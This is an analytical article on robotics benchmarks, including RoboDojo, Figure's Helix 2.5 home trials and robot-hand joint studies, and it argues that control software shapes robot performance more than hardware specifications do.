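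The event was mildly encouraging about Optimus's hardware. The robot's arms and hands could evidently hand over a drink when a person guided them, in a room that Tesla had prepared. But the event showed almost nothing about what a customer could leave the robot to do alone, because nobody outside the company knew which actions the software had chosen. A label stating who was in control at each moment would considerably change what viewers could conclude from the footage.

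### Why the scores don't rank the three arms

The physical results also include an average for each set-up, though these averages may not be a reliable comparison of the hardware. π0.5 completed 21.7% of its attempts with the Piper arms, 13.3% with the ARX X5 and 3.3% with the Piper X. Together, the ten policies succeeded 48, 17 and 2 times respectively, out of 600 attempts on each set-up.

But the set-ups had different tasks, so a low score may only mean that the tasks were harder. Two short tasks, stacking bowls and standing a bottle upright, account for 44 of the Piper's 48 successes and most of its advantage. On its other four tasks, the policies succeeded in 4 of 400 attempts, or 1%, which is lower than their 2.8% with the ARX X5. These results don't show whether the Piper is the better arm. The organisers could find out by running the bowl-stacking task on all three arms, with fresh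 demonstrations for each.

The operators scored 100% with every arm, so their scores can't show any differences between the arms either. Harder tasks, or a record of how long the operators took, would have been more informative.

### The simulated half

RoboDojo also has 42 simulated tasks, all for a pair of ARX X5 arms. Simulation made it practical for the organisers to test 30 policies, most of them with 150 attempts per task. Three experts did the same tasks through virtual reality headsets, with the same time limits and rules for success. Each had more than 1,000 hours of experience with simulated robots and had helped to build the dataset.

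| Type of task | What makes it hard | Best policy's success rate | Operators' success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | In half the attempts, new backgrounds, lighting, clutter and objects | 9.3% (Spatial Forcing) | 87.8% |
| Precision | Tight fits, such as a coin in a slot | 12.0% (X-VLA) | 64.0% |
| Long-horizon | Many steps in sequence | 14.9% (Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA) | 74.3% |
| Memory | The robot must act on something it can no longer see | 12.1% (Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA) | 74.3% |
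| Open | Instructions for goals with no demonstrations | 1.7% (π0.5) | 79.8% |
| Average of the five types | | 8.8% (Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA) | 76.0% |

The open tasks come closest to what a general-purpose robot would face. They use skills from the training data, such as grasping and pouring, in new combinations or for new goals. The operators did slightly better on these than on the simulated tasks overall, while the best policy almost always failed, so the limits of the arms don't explain its failures.

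The generalization tasks test this even more directly, because the organisers ran the same job in a familiar scene and in an altered one. Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA's progress score fell 93%, from 22.0 to 1.6. Spatial Forcing, a version of π0.5 with extra training in how objects are arranged in space, held up best among the leading policies, but its score still fell from 21.3 to 7.0. Changes to the objects, clutter, lighting and background removed most of the robot's performance, even though its hardware specifications stayed the same. A successful demonstration at the maker's site may therefore not carry over to the buyer's.

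The operators reached 76% in simulation but were perfect on the physical arms. The two halves use different tasks, so the simulated ones may be harder. Many of them also had tighter time limits. The headset and hand controllers may have made precise work awkward, which would fit with precision being the operators' weakest category.

Some evidence suggests that the simulated arms could do more than the operators achieved with them. For seven of the eight precision tasks, the organisers used motion-planning software instead of a person to make the training demonstrations. The software worked from detailed notes on each object, including where to grip it, that neither the policies nor the operators had. It produced 100 usable demonstrations for each of those tasks. Chen and colleagues don't report how often it failed, so these demonstrations show only that the movements were possible.

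All ten policies from the physical test also ran in simulation, but the two rankings only partly matched. π0.5 led these ten in both. InternVLA-A1 came second on the physical arms but eighth of the ten in simulation, while StarVLA-α fell from fourth in simulation to eighth on the physical arms. The rank correlation between the two sets of progress scores is about 0.58, where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 no relation. Chen and colleagues say they didn't design the two tests as matched pairs. The mismatch may reflect the different tasks and arms as much as any flaw in the simulator. Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA and Spatial Forcing, the top two policies in simulation, did not take part in the physical test.

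### Results since July

The July scores are out of date. Liangjiang New Area's *Liangjiang company tops RoboDojo benchmark for embodied AI* (2026) announced in late August that DM0.5, from the Chinese company Dexmal, had taken first place overall. By the end of September, the company Simate held first place, according to Gasgoo's *GenRobot Helps Simate Top the RoboDojo Embodied Intelligence Evaluation Leaderboard* (2026).

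In October, VPP2, a policy from the Chinese robot maker Robotera, took the lead with an average success rate of 32.3% and a progress score of 39.3 (高, 2026, *星动纪元VPP2获RoboDojo榜首*). The article lists these results under the categories of the simulated half, so the right comparison is with July's 8.8%. Success had more than tripled in about three months on the same simulated arms. VPP2 used only the standard training data, so extra demonstrations don't explain the gain. VPP2's success rate was still less than half the operators' 76%.

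General-purpose language models have also begun to control robots. One is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee had it paint the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm, with an impressive result after five rounds. *Exploration systématique des capacités de GPT-6 Astra comme politiques incarnées* (Le Fil Robotique, 2026) summarises a study in which Astra and π0.5 together reached 48% on a selection of RoboDojo tasks. This figure isn't comparable with VPP2's because the selection may be easier than the full set.

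Progress on physical robots has been fast too, but from a low base. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the leading language model fully completed about one in ten of the hardest tasks on RoboDojo-RC, a real-robot benchmark, in November. Each completed task cost about $115 in model use and took around 30 minutes, compared with an average of 36 seconds for the demonstrations in the original physical benchmark. A policy that eventually succeeds may still be too slow or expensive to be useful, which a success rate alone would not show.

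The robotics company XDOF's Ember-0 test gives a physical two-armed robot 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts and that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 41.2% two months later. The successor also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts. Those failures might well have been mistaken for a limit of the grippers. The software connecting the model to the arms may also have improved, but that would still be a change in control.

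In a smaller test, described in 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra used a robot arm to put a block in a bowl and succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts. It fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. The model may have failed at the puzzle because it was too imprecise, or because the arm's joints had too much play for a tight fit. Having a person try the puzzle with the same arm could help show which.

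## Figure's household trials: the same humanoid with different training data

In September 2026, the Californian company Figure tested two versions of its control software on the same model of humanoid, in 30 homes that were new to both. Figure had first trained one version on a huge collection of recordings of people. That version completed 56% of its trials, while the other, which had skipped that stage, completed 8%. Like RoboDojo, this comparison keeps the body the same and changes the control software, but it uses a walking robot in real homes instead of arms at a prepared table.

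The robot was Figure 03, whose predecessor worked at a BMW factory. *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026) lists it as 173 cm tall and 61 kg, with a payload of 20 kg, a top walking speed of 1.2 m/s and a running time of five hours. The policy is called Helix 2.5. Figure's founder, Adcock (2026), announced the results on X, where he said the company had rented the homes in the San Francisco Bay Area.

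### Three chores in 30 homes

Each version attempted each of three chores 140 times. The counts below come from Figure's chart. *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (박, 2026) reproduces the chart and the rules.

| Chore | What counted as success | Time limit | Without human recordings | With human recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a living room | All 13–15 scattered toys in a basket | 1 minute per toy | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
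| Folding towels | All four towels folded and in a basket | 3 minutes per towel | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Making a bed | Both pillows and both top corners of the duvet in place, duvet spread out | 1 minute per pillow and per side of the duvet | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure's text gives the lower total as 9%, but the counts in the chart come to 8.3%. Some press reports repeat the 9%, including *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026).

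Figure gave no partial credit, so a folded towel that missed the basket counted as a failure. If somebody had to step in for safety, the trial stopped and also counted as a failure. Before each trial, people scattered the toys, dropped crumpled towels and messed up the bed, without following a fixed layout. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) reports that a person also handed the robot its basket in the demonstration video.

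Figure describes the results as "zero-shot", which usually means doing a task without training for it. Here it means that the robot was trained for the chores but had not encountered the homes or objects before. Figure trained a separate policy for each chore on data it had collected elsewhere, then used each policy unchanged in all 30 homes. The robot used the sofas, beds and tables already there. Figure obtained the toys, towels and bedding separately, and an AI model and human reviewers checked that none of them appeared in the data for the three chores. A customer who wanted a different chore, such as cleaning a bath, would probably have to wait for Figure to train another policy.

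Even with these limits, the trials, unlike most demonstrations, tested whether a robot's skills transfer to new settings. Epoch AI, a research group, advises against assuming that skills transfer unless someone has explicitly shown it, because most demonstrations use robots tuned to one task in one place.

The human recordings come from a dataset called Index, to which more than 90,000 people contribute each week. It grows by about 35 minutes of recordings every second, or about 50,000 hours per day. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* reports that each of the three chores made up no more than 1.90% of the recordings used for Helix 2.5. Since 1.9% of a single day's recordings would be about 960 hours, the model may have learned from a great many people folding towels before Figure gave it any towel-folding data of its own.

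### How much the counts prove

The 48-point gap is too large to be due to chance. If all the trials were independent, the standard error would be about 2.4 percentage points on the 56% and 1.3 on the 8%. They were not fully independent, since a low bed or a dark room would affect every attempt in that home. But even if each home counted as a single trial, the gap would be more than four standard errors. The version with human recordings also did far better on every chore.

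Figure kept the network design, training method, data for each chore and test conditions the same. That makes the cause of the gap clearer than in the DARPA finals, where the Atlas teams also differed in funding, operators and practice.

The comparison favored Index, though, because the weaker version's network started from random values and learned each chore only from Figure's data for that chore. Few developers would build a household robot that way today. Figure's previous model, Helix 02, started from a network already trained on images and text, and the policies in the RoboDojo test were all pretrained too. The trials show that pretraining on Index is much better than no pretraining, but not how much better it is than other kinds of pretraining. A version that started as Helix 02 did might have scored well above 8%.

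Outsiders also have to trust Figure's counts. Adcock posted four hours of video, or about 34 seconds for each of the 420 trials with the stronger version. In the demonstration that 智东西 describes, tidying a room took about a minute and a half and folding four towels took more than five minutes, so at normal speed the video can show only a small part of the test. Figure also chose the homes. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), which is otherwise fairly positive, says they still looked like 30 well-lit show flats.

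The totals do not separate failures in which the robot ran out of time from those in which somebody had to stop it for safety. A family could live with a robot that leaves one toy on the floor, but not with one that regularly has to be stopped before it hurts somebody.

Competitors criticised the results soon after Figure published them. Tony Zhao, who runs the household robot company Sunday Robotics, pointed out that the robot fails nearly half the time and argued that useful work requires reliability as well as generalisation. This is a reasonable objection. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of the robot tidying the room, folding the towels and making the bed successfully on one visit would be

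0.40 × 0.62 × 0.67 ≈ 0.17

However, the chores are long, so the robot's success rate for a whole chore is lower than its success rate for each object. If the attempts at the 14 toys are independent, the robot must succeed with each toy about 94% of the time to clear the whole room 40% of the time. Under the same assumption, the 62% success rate for the towels corresponds to about 89% per towel.

Nikolai Ensslen, who co-founded the motion-control company Synapticon, went further and argued that the numbers prove that Figure's approach, which trains a policy to imitate examples, does not generalise at all. This seems too strong. If unfamiliar homes were the main cause of the failures, a policy trained in the place where it works should do much better. Figure compared Helix 2.5 with a Helix 02 policy trained on data from the environment where it was tested, and 腾讯科技 reports that Helix 2.5 reached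 a similar success rate with half as much data for the chore. This suggests that many of the failures happened because the chores are difficult, and would have happened in a familiar home too.

### Why the specification sheet cannot show the difference

With the same body b, the success rate S(b, c, t) averaged 56% across the three chores under one policy and 8% under the other. A forecast based only on the hardware specifications would have to be the same for both policies. The forecast with the smallest worst-case error would be about 32%, which is off by 24 percentage points in each case.

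Adding the network's type, size and command rate to the specification sheet would not distinguish Figure's two policies. They had the same design and differed only in their weights, the connection values set in training. The only way to find out how well a set of weights works is to run the robot or rely on someone who has.

The chores also came nowhere near most of the limits on the spec sheet. Toys, towels and pillows weigh far less than the 20 kg payload, and no chore came close to draining the five-hour battery. Speed could have mattered more because the chores had time limits, but both versions had the same legs and arms.

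The stronger version's results show that Figure 03 is physically able to do these chores in at least 56% of the situations the trials covered. As with the human operators in RoboDojo, this is only a lower bound. Some of the other 183 attempts may have failed because a finger was too thick to get under a towel or a camera couldn't see behind a sofa.

### How the body could matter through its training data

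The evidence so far seems to show clearly that software mattered more than hardware. The best counterargument is that the human recordings may have helped so much because of Figure 03's humanoid shape.

A recording of a person is not a set of instructions for a robot. Suppose that it gives the positions of a person's wrist and fingertips, x. The robot needs joint angles q that put its own wrist and fingertips, at positions f(q), as close to those as possible:

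choose q to minimise ‖f(q) − x‖²

Pei calls this conversion retargeting. It can leave almost no error if the robot's arms and fingers have similar proportions to a person's and bend in the same places. A two-jaw gripper cannot match five fingertips, so a designer has to choose which parts of the movement to keep and discard the rest. Even a policy that never makes this conversion explicitly has to learn how human movements relate to what the robot's joints can do, which is probably easier if the two bodies are alike.

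Camera placement raises a similar issue. A person making a bed with a head-mounted camera records the scene from about head height, with two arms reaching in from below. A humanoid of similar height has nearly the same view, while a robot with a camera on a low mast views the bed from the side. Pei writes that a hand whose joints and camera placement mirror a person's can reuse human data with little retargeting error.

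If this is right, the control c depends partly on the body b, because the same recordings produce a better policy on one body than on another. Figure's earlier work suggests that the company relies on this. *Introducing Helix 02* describes a part of Helix 02 that controls balance and posture, which learned from over 1,000 hours of human movement converted to the robot's joints. Doing the same for a robot with wheels and a single arm would be much harder.

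In *Project Go-Big*, Figure also trained a humanoid to navigate from human video alone. The policy's output was a speed and direction across the floor. A wheeled robot could follow the same commands, so the result doesn't show that a human-like body was necessary.

A proper test of the idea would compare the success rates of a human-like robot and a less human-like one, each trained with and without the human recordings. If the recordings raise the human-like robot's success rate by more, then the body matters because it affects how much a robot gains from the data. Figure's trials made the comparison only for the human-like robot.

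According to Pei's survey, published in November, a project called Liber-0 found that a more human-like robot benefited more from the same human data, which is the kind of difference this test is meant to detect. This is the most direct evidence for the argument, but it deserves less confidence than Figure's comparison because it is one project's result, reported here second-hand. Robots that differ in shape also usually differ in motors, sensors and precision of movement, and if Liber-0 compared only two or three robots, any of those could explain the difference. Pei also warns that readers cannot reconstruct missing trial counts and error bars from headline scores, and concludes that there is still limited evidence that contact-heavy skills transfer between hands of different shapes.

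Liber-0 also reports that 10,000 hours of data from people wearing gloves produced better results than 2 million hours of web video, which is 200 times as much. This is easier to believe, because the later training was identical and there is an obvious explanation. A glove can measure where each finger is, whereas in a video the object often hides the fingers. It is still a single result, and it doesn't show that an hour of glove data is worth 200 hours of video in general. Much web video has nothing to do with handling objects, and better-chosen video might have done much better.

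Other work suggests that well-chosen video can be very useful. *EgoScale* (2026) trained a model for robot hands on 20,854 hours of first-person video labelled with people's actions. Its prediction error fell by about the same amount each time the hours of video doubled, and Pei notes that the robots also completed more of their tasks. Figure found a similar pattern when it trained four models on increasing amounts of Index data, up to eight times the smallest amount. Using the three models trained on less data, it predicted the fourth model's error very accurately. But that error measures how well a model predicts the robot's next movement, and reducing it steadily does not guarantee that the robot will complete steadily more chores.

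More human data does not always help. Pei describes a project called DexWild in which a 5:1 ratio of human to robot data gave worse results than a 2:1 ratio.

The glove result also complicates the case for human-like robots. Some developers build the glove to match the robot's hand, so the wearer can only make movements the robot can copy. The data then closely matches the robot even if its hand looks nothing like a person's, but the recordings usually need further conversion before they can be used for a different hand. A company whose robot has a human-like hand can draw on recordings from anybody, which is an advantage if it wants 90,000 contributors a week.

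Even if shape does matter in this way, the usual specifications would describe it poorly. A joint count does not show whether the joints are where a person's are, and Figure 03's height gives only a rough idea of where its head camera is. The useful measurements would be the lengths of the arm and finger segments, the range of each joint, and the position and field of view of each camera. Makers could publish these fairly easily, but a buyer would also need to know what kind of recordings the policy learned from.

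### Simpler robots in homes and on laundry

Physical Intelligence, which makes the policy that R-noid uses, has tested a much less human-like robot that has two arms with two-jaw grippers on a wheeled base. The company's *π0.5* (2025) reports that this robot could clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. Success fell when the company left out recordings from other kinds of robots, so a robot can evidently learn something from data recorded on robots with different bodies.

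It is hard to say whether the simpler body did worse than Figure 03, because the two companies used different homes, chores and scoring rules, and π0.5 is more than a year older than Helix 2.5. Scores for the same policy also vary a lot between tests. In RoboDojo, π0.5 completed only 12.8% of its attempts, on tasks that did not require it to move around. The results do show that a robot can do some household work in an unfamiliar home without legs or fingers. But wheels need a clear path across the floor, and Figure chose its chores partly because they involve moving through narrow spaces, such as the gap beside a bed.

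Laundry is a slightly closer comparison. Sunday Robotics reports that its ACT-2 policy folded 778 of 785 garments, or 99.1%. At that rate, a robot would fold four in a row about 96% of the time, compared with 62% for Figure 03's towels. 极客公园 warns against comparing the two directly, because each Sunday trial involved one garment, while Figure's robot had to fold four towels and put them all in a basket. Zhao, who criticised Figure's reliability, also has an obvious interest in the comparison.

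The most informative result for simpler bodies comes from π0.7, Physical Intelligence's newer policy. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that π0.7 folded T-shirts with an 80% success rate using a pair of UR5e arms, a common industrial model, although Physical Intelligence had collected no folding data for those arms. This tested a policy on an unfamiliar robot, rather than in an unfamiliar home as Figure's trials did.

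According to Physical Intelligence, experienced human operators did about as well as π0.7 when they first tried to fold T-shirts with the same arms. Some of π0.7's remaining failures may therefore be due to the arms, which are bulky and were not designed for laundry. But the operators may also have failed because they had not practiced with the arms. If their success rate rose to nearly 100% after a week of practice, the arms would not be what limited π0.7.

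## One hand with its joints locked in stages: what extra degrees of freedom add

The robots' bodies stayed the same in the RoboDojo and Figure tests, so the results could not show how much a better body would have helped. In April 2026, Liconti and colleagues at ETH Zurich published a test that instead varied the number of working joints in a single robot hand. They locked some joints in software and had a person control the rest. The hand generally scored higher with all 16 joints free than with 5, but much of the gain came from particular joints on particular tasks, and scores on a few tasks hardly changed.

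### The tasks and the score

The researchers based their set of tests, POMDAR, on published classifications of hand movements so that it would cover the main ways people use their hands. The classifications gave 14 patterns for moving an object within the hand, such as the small finger movements that guide a pen, and 33 types of grasp. Sixteen of the grasps occur within the 14 patterns, so one task could often test both. The researchers also merged patterns that need nearly the same action. For example, they combined three patterns for turning a very small object with the thumb and index finger into one task, removing a plastic screw from a threaded hole. This left 12 manipulation tasks and 6 grasping tasks, all using parts that a laboratory can 3D-print.

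In most of the manipulation tasks, a rod or rail limits how the object can move. In one group, the hand must tilt an object from side to side to get it past a series of notches while the arm pulls it upward. The tilt required grows from 15° to 45° each way. In another group, the hand works scissors, chopsticks or another object along a rail with increasingly sharp bends. These restrictions make it hard for the operator to use gravity, the palm or a swing of the arm instead of the fingers.

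Each attempt gets a score:

score = 0.8 × correctness + 0.2 × speed

Correctness is the share of the task that the hand completed, such as the fraction of notches it passed. In the grasping tasks, it is 0 if the hand fails to lift the object, 0.5 if it lifts the object but drops it, and 1 if it moves the object successfully. Speed is the average time people took divided by the time the robot took. Liconti and colleagues got the human times by having six people do every task three times with their own hands.

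Suppose the robot hand clears three of the four bends in a task and works at a quarter of human speed. Its score is

0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.60 + 0.05 = 0.65

Correctness is a kind of progress score, and speed has little weight. A hand that completed every task at a tenth of human speed would score 0.82 but would be too slow for most paid work.

### Four versions of the ORCA hand

The hand was an ORCA, an open-source design with five digits moved by tendons. Three of POMDAR's five designers had also worked on the hand. Some of its joints bend the fingers, and others move them apart or together (abduction and adduction).

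| Version | Free joints | Sideways movement |
|---|---|---|
| Thumb and index finger | 5 | No |
| Three digits | 7 (inferred) | No |
| Five digits | 11 (inferred) | No |
| Whole hand | 16 | Yes |

Liconti and colleagues give joint counts for the first and last versions. The counts for the two versions in between can be calculated by assuming that every digit has one sideways joint and that the four fingers are otherwise alike.

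All four versions had the same motors, finger lengths and fingertips. They also used the same seven-joint Franka arm, operator and motion-capture glove, which tracked 22 points on the operator's hand and forearm. For each task and version, the operator practiced five times and then made 20 recorded attempts. The locked fingers were still attached, so the version with two working digits was not equivalent to a gripper designed with only two.

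Under perfect control, freeing more joints could never lower the hand's best possible success rate S, because the controller could hold the extra joints still. The direction of the overall trend is therefore unsurprising, and the useful information is how much each step added and on which tasks. A human operator doesn't have perfect control, though, and could in principle have done worse with more joints to manage.

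### Where the extra joints helped

All four versions could pick up all six objects in the grasping tasks, even with only the thumb and index finger working. Going from two digits to three produced a "substantial performance gain", mainly because the hand held the objects more securely. This is probably because an object held at two points can swing around the line between them, and a third contact away from that line resists the swing. Going from three digits to five, still without sideways movement, added little. If the inferred counts are right, the first two extra joints helped with grasping much more than the next four.

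Extra fingers made the robot's hold on small objects much more reliable, but for large objects their main benefit was faster movement.

Only some versions of the hand, however, could do certain manipulation tasks, including squeeze, palmar and chopsticks, because these need the thumb or several fingers to move sideways. Human hands seem to work similarly. *Do Robots Really Need Anthropomorphic Hands?* notes that people's precision grasps depend more on moving the fingers sideways independently than on bending them independently, because this lets a finger meet the thumb precisely.

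For scissors, the threaded screw and the pinch task, the operator used the same strategy with every version and got similar scores. A buyer who needed a robot only for jobs like these would gain little from the extra joints. No version, even the one with 16 joints, could reliably do the continuous-rotation tasks in which a clutch holds the object up. The cause could be the hand or the way this operator controlled it with the glove, and the test cannot distinguish the two.

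The researchers added sideways movement only in the last step, when all five digits were already working, so their results don't show how much it would add to a hand with fewer digits. A three-digit hand with sideways movement in each digit would have about 10 joints, one fewer than the five-digit hand without it, but it might still manage some tasks that the five-digit hand could not. If so, adding joints in a different order would have produced a different curve of score against joint count.

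### How far the ORCA results carry

Liconti and colleagues warn against reading their results as a general rule linking joint count to ability. They chose which joints to lock on one hand. They also sized the objects for human-like hands, which may put hands of other shapes at a disadvantage. The tasks don't test pushing, tossing or flipping.

One operator made all the attempts, so the scores reflect the hand, glove and operator together. Another person might have gained more or less from the extra joints. The operator also knew which version was in use. If the tests ran from the simplest version to the most complex, practice could explain some of the improvement.

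Testing four versions of the hand 20 times on each of 18 tasks would take 1,440 attempts, but the team recorded 1,140 and says it excluded "non-repeated cases". If it skipped some versions because it assumed the operator would use the same strategy, the flat results on those tasks would partly reflect that assumption.

To check how much the control equipment mattered, the researchers repeated two of the notch tasks with the glove replaced by an Apple Vision Pro, a headset that tracks the wearer's hands with cameras. The arm, hand and control software stayed the same, but scores were consistently lower with the headset, mainly because the operator's thumb hid the other fingers from its cameras. A joint only helps if the controller has the information to position it. So a maker that added joints to a robot with poor hand tracking might see little improvement in its demonstrations, and the result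 of comparing two makers' hands could depend on the trackers they used.

The restrictions on the arm may also make finger joints look more valuable than they would be in ordinary work. *A Reconfigurable Dual-Opposition Architecture for Single-Hand Assembly and Manipulation* (2026) describes a similar locking test on a different hand, with the arm free to move. Its designers locked the sideways joints of all four fingers and had a person attempt several assembly jobs. The hand could no longer keep two screws turning together or line up a cap with a glue stick, but it could still route a cable, because the arm moved the whole hand instead. When they fixed the palm's width, the hand could not adapt to screws at different spacings but could still route a cable. These demonstrations did not include success counts, but they suggest that sideways finger joints matter most when a hand must adjust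 one held part relative to another, since moving the arm would move both together.

### Six different hands in simulation

Locking a hand's joints shows what those joints add to that design, but a buyer has to choose between different hands. *DexMachina* (Mandi, Hou and colleagues, 2025) compared six existing designs in simulation. It used the same training method for every hand, without adapting it to any of them, and trained a new policy for each pair of hands on each task.

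The policies had to reproduce a recording of a person handling an object with moving parts. In one task, the robot picks up a waffle iron, opens and closes the lid, flips the iron back and forth, and opens and closes the lid again, all in mid-air. At the start of training, simulated forces alone moved the object along the recorded path. The training program then weakened these forces as the policy learned to move the object. The final score measured how closely each part of the object followed the recording.

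Larger hands with a motor for every joint learned faster and scored higher. It is hard to tell whether the motors or the size helped, because the larger hands also had longer fingers. The Allegro, a bulky four-fingered hand with 16 motors, did surprisingly well, and Mandi and colleagues credit its long fingers with keeping objects steady.

Among three hands of similar size, the Schunk hand, which has driven fingertips and a folding palm, did better on average than the Inspire and Ability hands. The Inspire, described earlier, has twelve joints but only six that move independently, and the Ability also has six active DoF. This is evidence that active DoF are more useful than coupled ones, although it can't show whether the fingertips or the palm made the difference.

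Robots whose hands had fewer motors often did the task differently. To close a notebook, a robot with one of the better-equipped hand models held it up with its left hand and closed the cover with its right. The Inspire policy used both hands to steady the notebook and close it. On a kitchen mixer, the Allegro closed the lid with its long fingers, while the Schunk policy relied more on moving the wrist. A missing finger joint may therefore matter little if the wrist or the other hand is free to help, but it would probably matter more if the other hand were busy or the robot were working in a cramped cupboard.

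These results have not been checked on physical hands. In simulation, the policies received each object's exact position, which real cameras can't provide, and the researchers had to estimate properties such as the hands' mass. They also expect the larger hands to do badly with small objects such as tweezers, so a different set of objects could have changed the ranking.

### Two hands with 16 joints each

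The number of active DoF does not seem to be a sufficient guide to ability, since two hands with the same number can perform differently. The Allegro and the LEAP hand both have four fingers (one of them a thumb) and 16 motors, but Shaw, Agarwal and Pathak (2023), who designed the LEAP at Carnegie Mellon University, found in *LEAP Hand* that it performed better. They also designed it to sell for far less than the Allegro. Its parts cost $2,000, while the Allegro sells for about $16,000.

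The main difference in design is at the knuckle. A human knuckle works like a ball joint, so a finger can bend and move sideways from the same point. A robot with motors inside its fingers needs two separate joints for this, and the direction of the second joint's axis determines when it is useful. For a straight finger of length L, turning that joint at a rate ω moves the fingertip at a speed of

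v = ω × L × sin φ

where φ is the angle between the finger and the joint's axis. At 90° the fingertip gets the full movement, and at 30° it gets half. At 0° the finger only spins around its own length and the fingertip stays where it is.

On the Allegro, the sideways joint's axis lies in the plane of the palm. When a finger is straight, φ is close to zero and the joint has almost no effect. Some other hands have the axis perpendicular to the palm, which works when the finger is straight but fails when it bends to a right angle. Shaw and colleagues attached the LEAP's axis to the first section of the finger, so it stays perpendicular to that section however far the finger bends. A specification sheet would list one joint for each of these designs.

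This affects how easily a finger can meet the thumb. The Allegro's index finger and thumb can touch within a volume of about 409 cm³, compared with 1,126 cm³ for the LEAP. Shaw and colleagues also built a control hand, the LEAP-C, from the same motors and parts as the LEAP but with the axis perpendicular to the palm. Its index finger and thumb can touch within a volume of 835 cm³.

They then had people control each robot hand with a tracking glove to grasp objects, and pushed on the object until it slipped or the force reached 20 newtons (N), roughly the weight of 2 kg.

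| Object | LEAP | LEAP-C | Allegro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan, held by the rim | 20 N | 20 N | 20 N |
| One-inch cube | 20 N | 20 N | 20 N |
| Golf ball | 16 N | 20 N | 7 N |
| Wine glass | 20 N | 20 N | 4 N |
| Chopsticks | 16 N | 13 N | 0 N |
| Wooden cylinder, held like a cigarette | 4 N | 5 N | 0 N |

The Allegro matched the other hands on the pan and the cube, but it could not properly form the chopstick or cigarette grasps, which need straight fingers to move sideways. Its poor result with the golf ball probably has more to do with its weaker motors. In a separate pulling test, a flexed Allegro finger gave way at 8.5 N and a LEAP finger at 19.5 N.

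In simulation, the LEAP also turned a cube in its palm at 0.229 radians per second, compared with 0.083 for the Allegro. At those speeds, a full turn would take about 27 seconds with the LEAP and 76 with the Allegro. The Allegro had to let go of the cube periodically because it could not support the sides.

The LEAP-C, the control hand without the LEAP's new knuckle, turned the cube almost as fast as the LEAP, at 0.221 radians per second. Shaw and colleagues write that its grasps were weaker, but in their force test it matched or beat the LEAP on everything except the chopsticks. In these tests, being able to move straight fingers sideways seems to have helped much more than keeping that ability when the fingers bend.

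The gap was also smaller on everyday tasks. A trained operator controlled each hand through a camera on ten jobs, such as stacking cups, opening a drawer and picking up scissors. The LEAP averaged 79% success and the Allegro 70%, though the Allegro did slightly better with the scissors. The two hands needed different software to translate the operator's movements, because the LEAP's joints correspond more closely to a person's. Some of the LEAP's advantage may therefore come from being easier to control. The LEAP's designers also ran the tests, so an independent comparison is valuable.

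### The same two hands in an independent test

In *Concurrent Prehensile and Nonprehensile Manipulation*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) at the University of Southern California compared robot hands under autonomous control. They mounted each hand on the same model of arm and collected the same amount of demonstration data for each. In one task, the robot had to pick up an object, pull open a drawer with the object still in hand, and put the object inside. In another, it had to push open a container's lid instead.

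Their main control method stores short pieces of human demonstrations. When the robot sees an object, the software finds the demonstration whose object is most similar in shape, lines up the hand in the same way and replays the recorded movement. They compared this with a diffusion policy, a neural network trained on the same demonstrations to generate movements. Each figure below is the number of successes in 34 attempts.

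| Control method | LEAP, drawer | LEAP, container | Allegro, container |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying the closest demonstration | 22 | 23 | 20 |
| Diffusion policy | 7 | 12 | 2 |

With the replay method, the LEAP led on the container task by only three successes, which could easily be luck. The Allegro did better than the LEAP on the drawer task, which Jiang and colleagues put down partly to the Allegro's steady handling of small and thin objects. Neither hand was better overall, which corrects the LEAP designers' own results.

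The diffusion policy's results were very different, and they show why testing two hands under one controller can mislead. On the container task, the policy succeeded 12 times with the LEAP and twice with the Allegro, a gap too large to dismiss as chance variation between attempts. A laboratory that had tested only this policy might have concluded that the LEAP was far better for the job. But the researchers found that the policy's performance varied noticeably between training runs, so the gap may have little to do with the hands.

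Changing the control method also made a larger difference than changing the hand. On the container task, the better method raised the number of successes from 12 to 23 with the LEAP hand and from 2 to 20 with the Allegro. Both hands kept all 16 joints throughout.

### Which joints help with which jobs

The evidence suggests that for picking up and moving objects, a third digit helps much more than a fourth and fifth. For using chopsticks, or adjusting one small part against another in the same hand, sideways finger movement matters more than extra fingers that only bend. A movable palm can help with gripping parts of varying width and with turning objects. Pei reports that, under policies trained by trial and error, the ISyHand hand was significantly better at reorienting a cube with a jointed palm than with a fixed one. Extra joints may add nothing for a simple pinch or for using scissors.

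Removing a joint can even be a reasonable improvement. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (2025) describes a hand in which the ring and little fingers share a single sideways joint. Its designers saw no loss of ability from the missing joint, but this is weak evidence because harder tasks might have revealed one. The hand's wide spread let it grasp an object 200 mm across. The designers also point out that each extra joint needs another motor and can fail. Ranking hands by joint count would still place this one lower for a change that made it simpler.

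A total count can't represent any of these differences. There are 4,368 ways to leave 11 of the ORCA hand's 16 joints free, and every one would count as an 11-DoF hand on a specification sheet. Some would have a thumb that could hardly move, while others would have a good thumb and two capable fingers, with the rest of the hand locked. Even a full list of the joints would leave out their strength. Pei cites a hand with 16 driven joints that can form all 33 standard grasps. Its peak fingertip force averages only 2.14 N, about the weight of a 220 g object, so it could be too weak to open a jar even with the right grasp.

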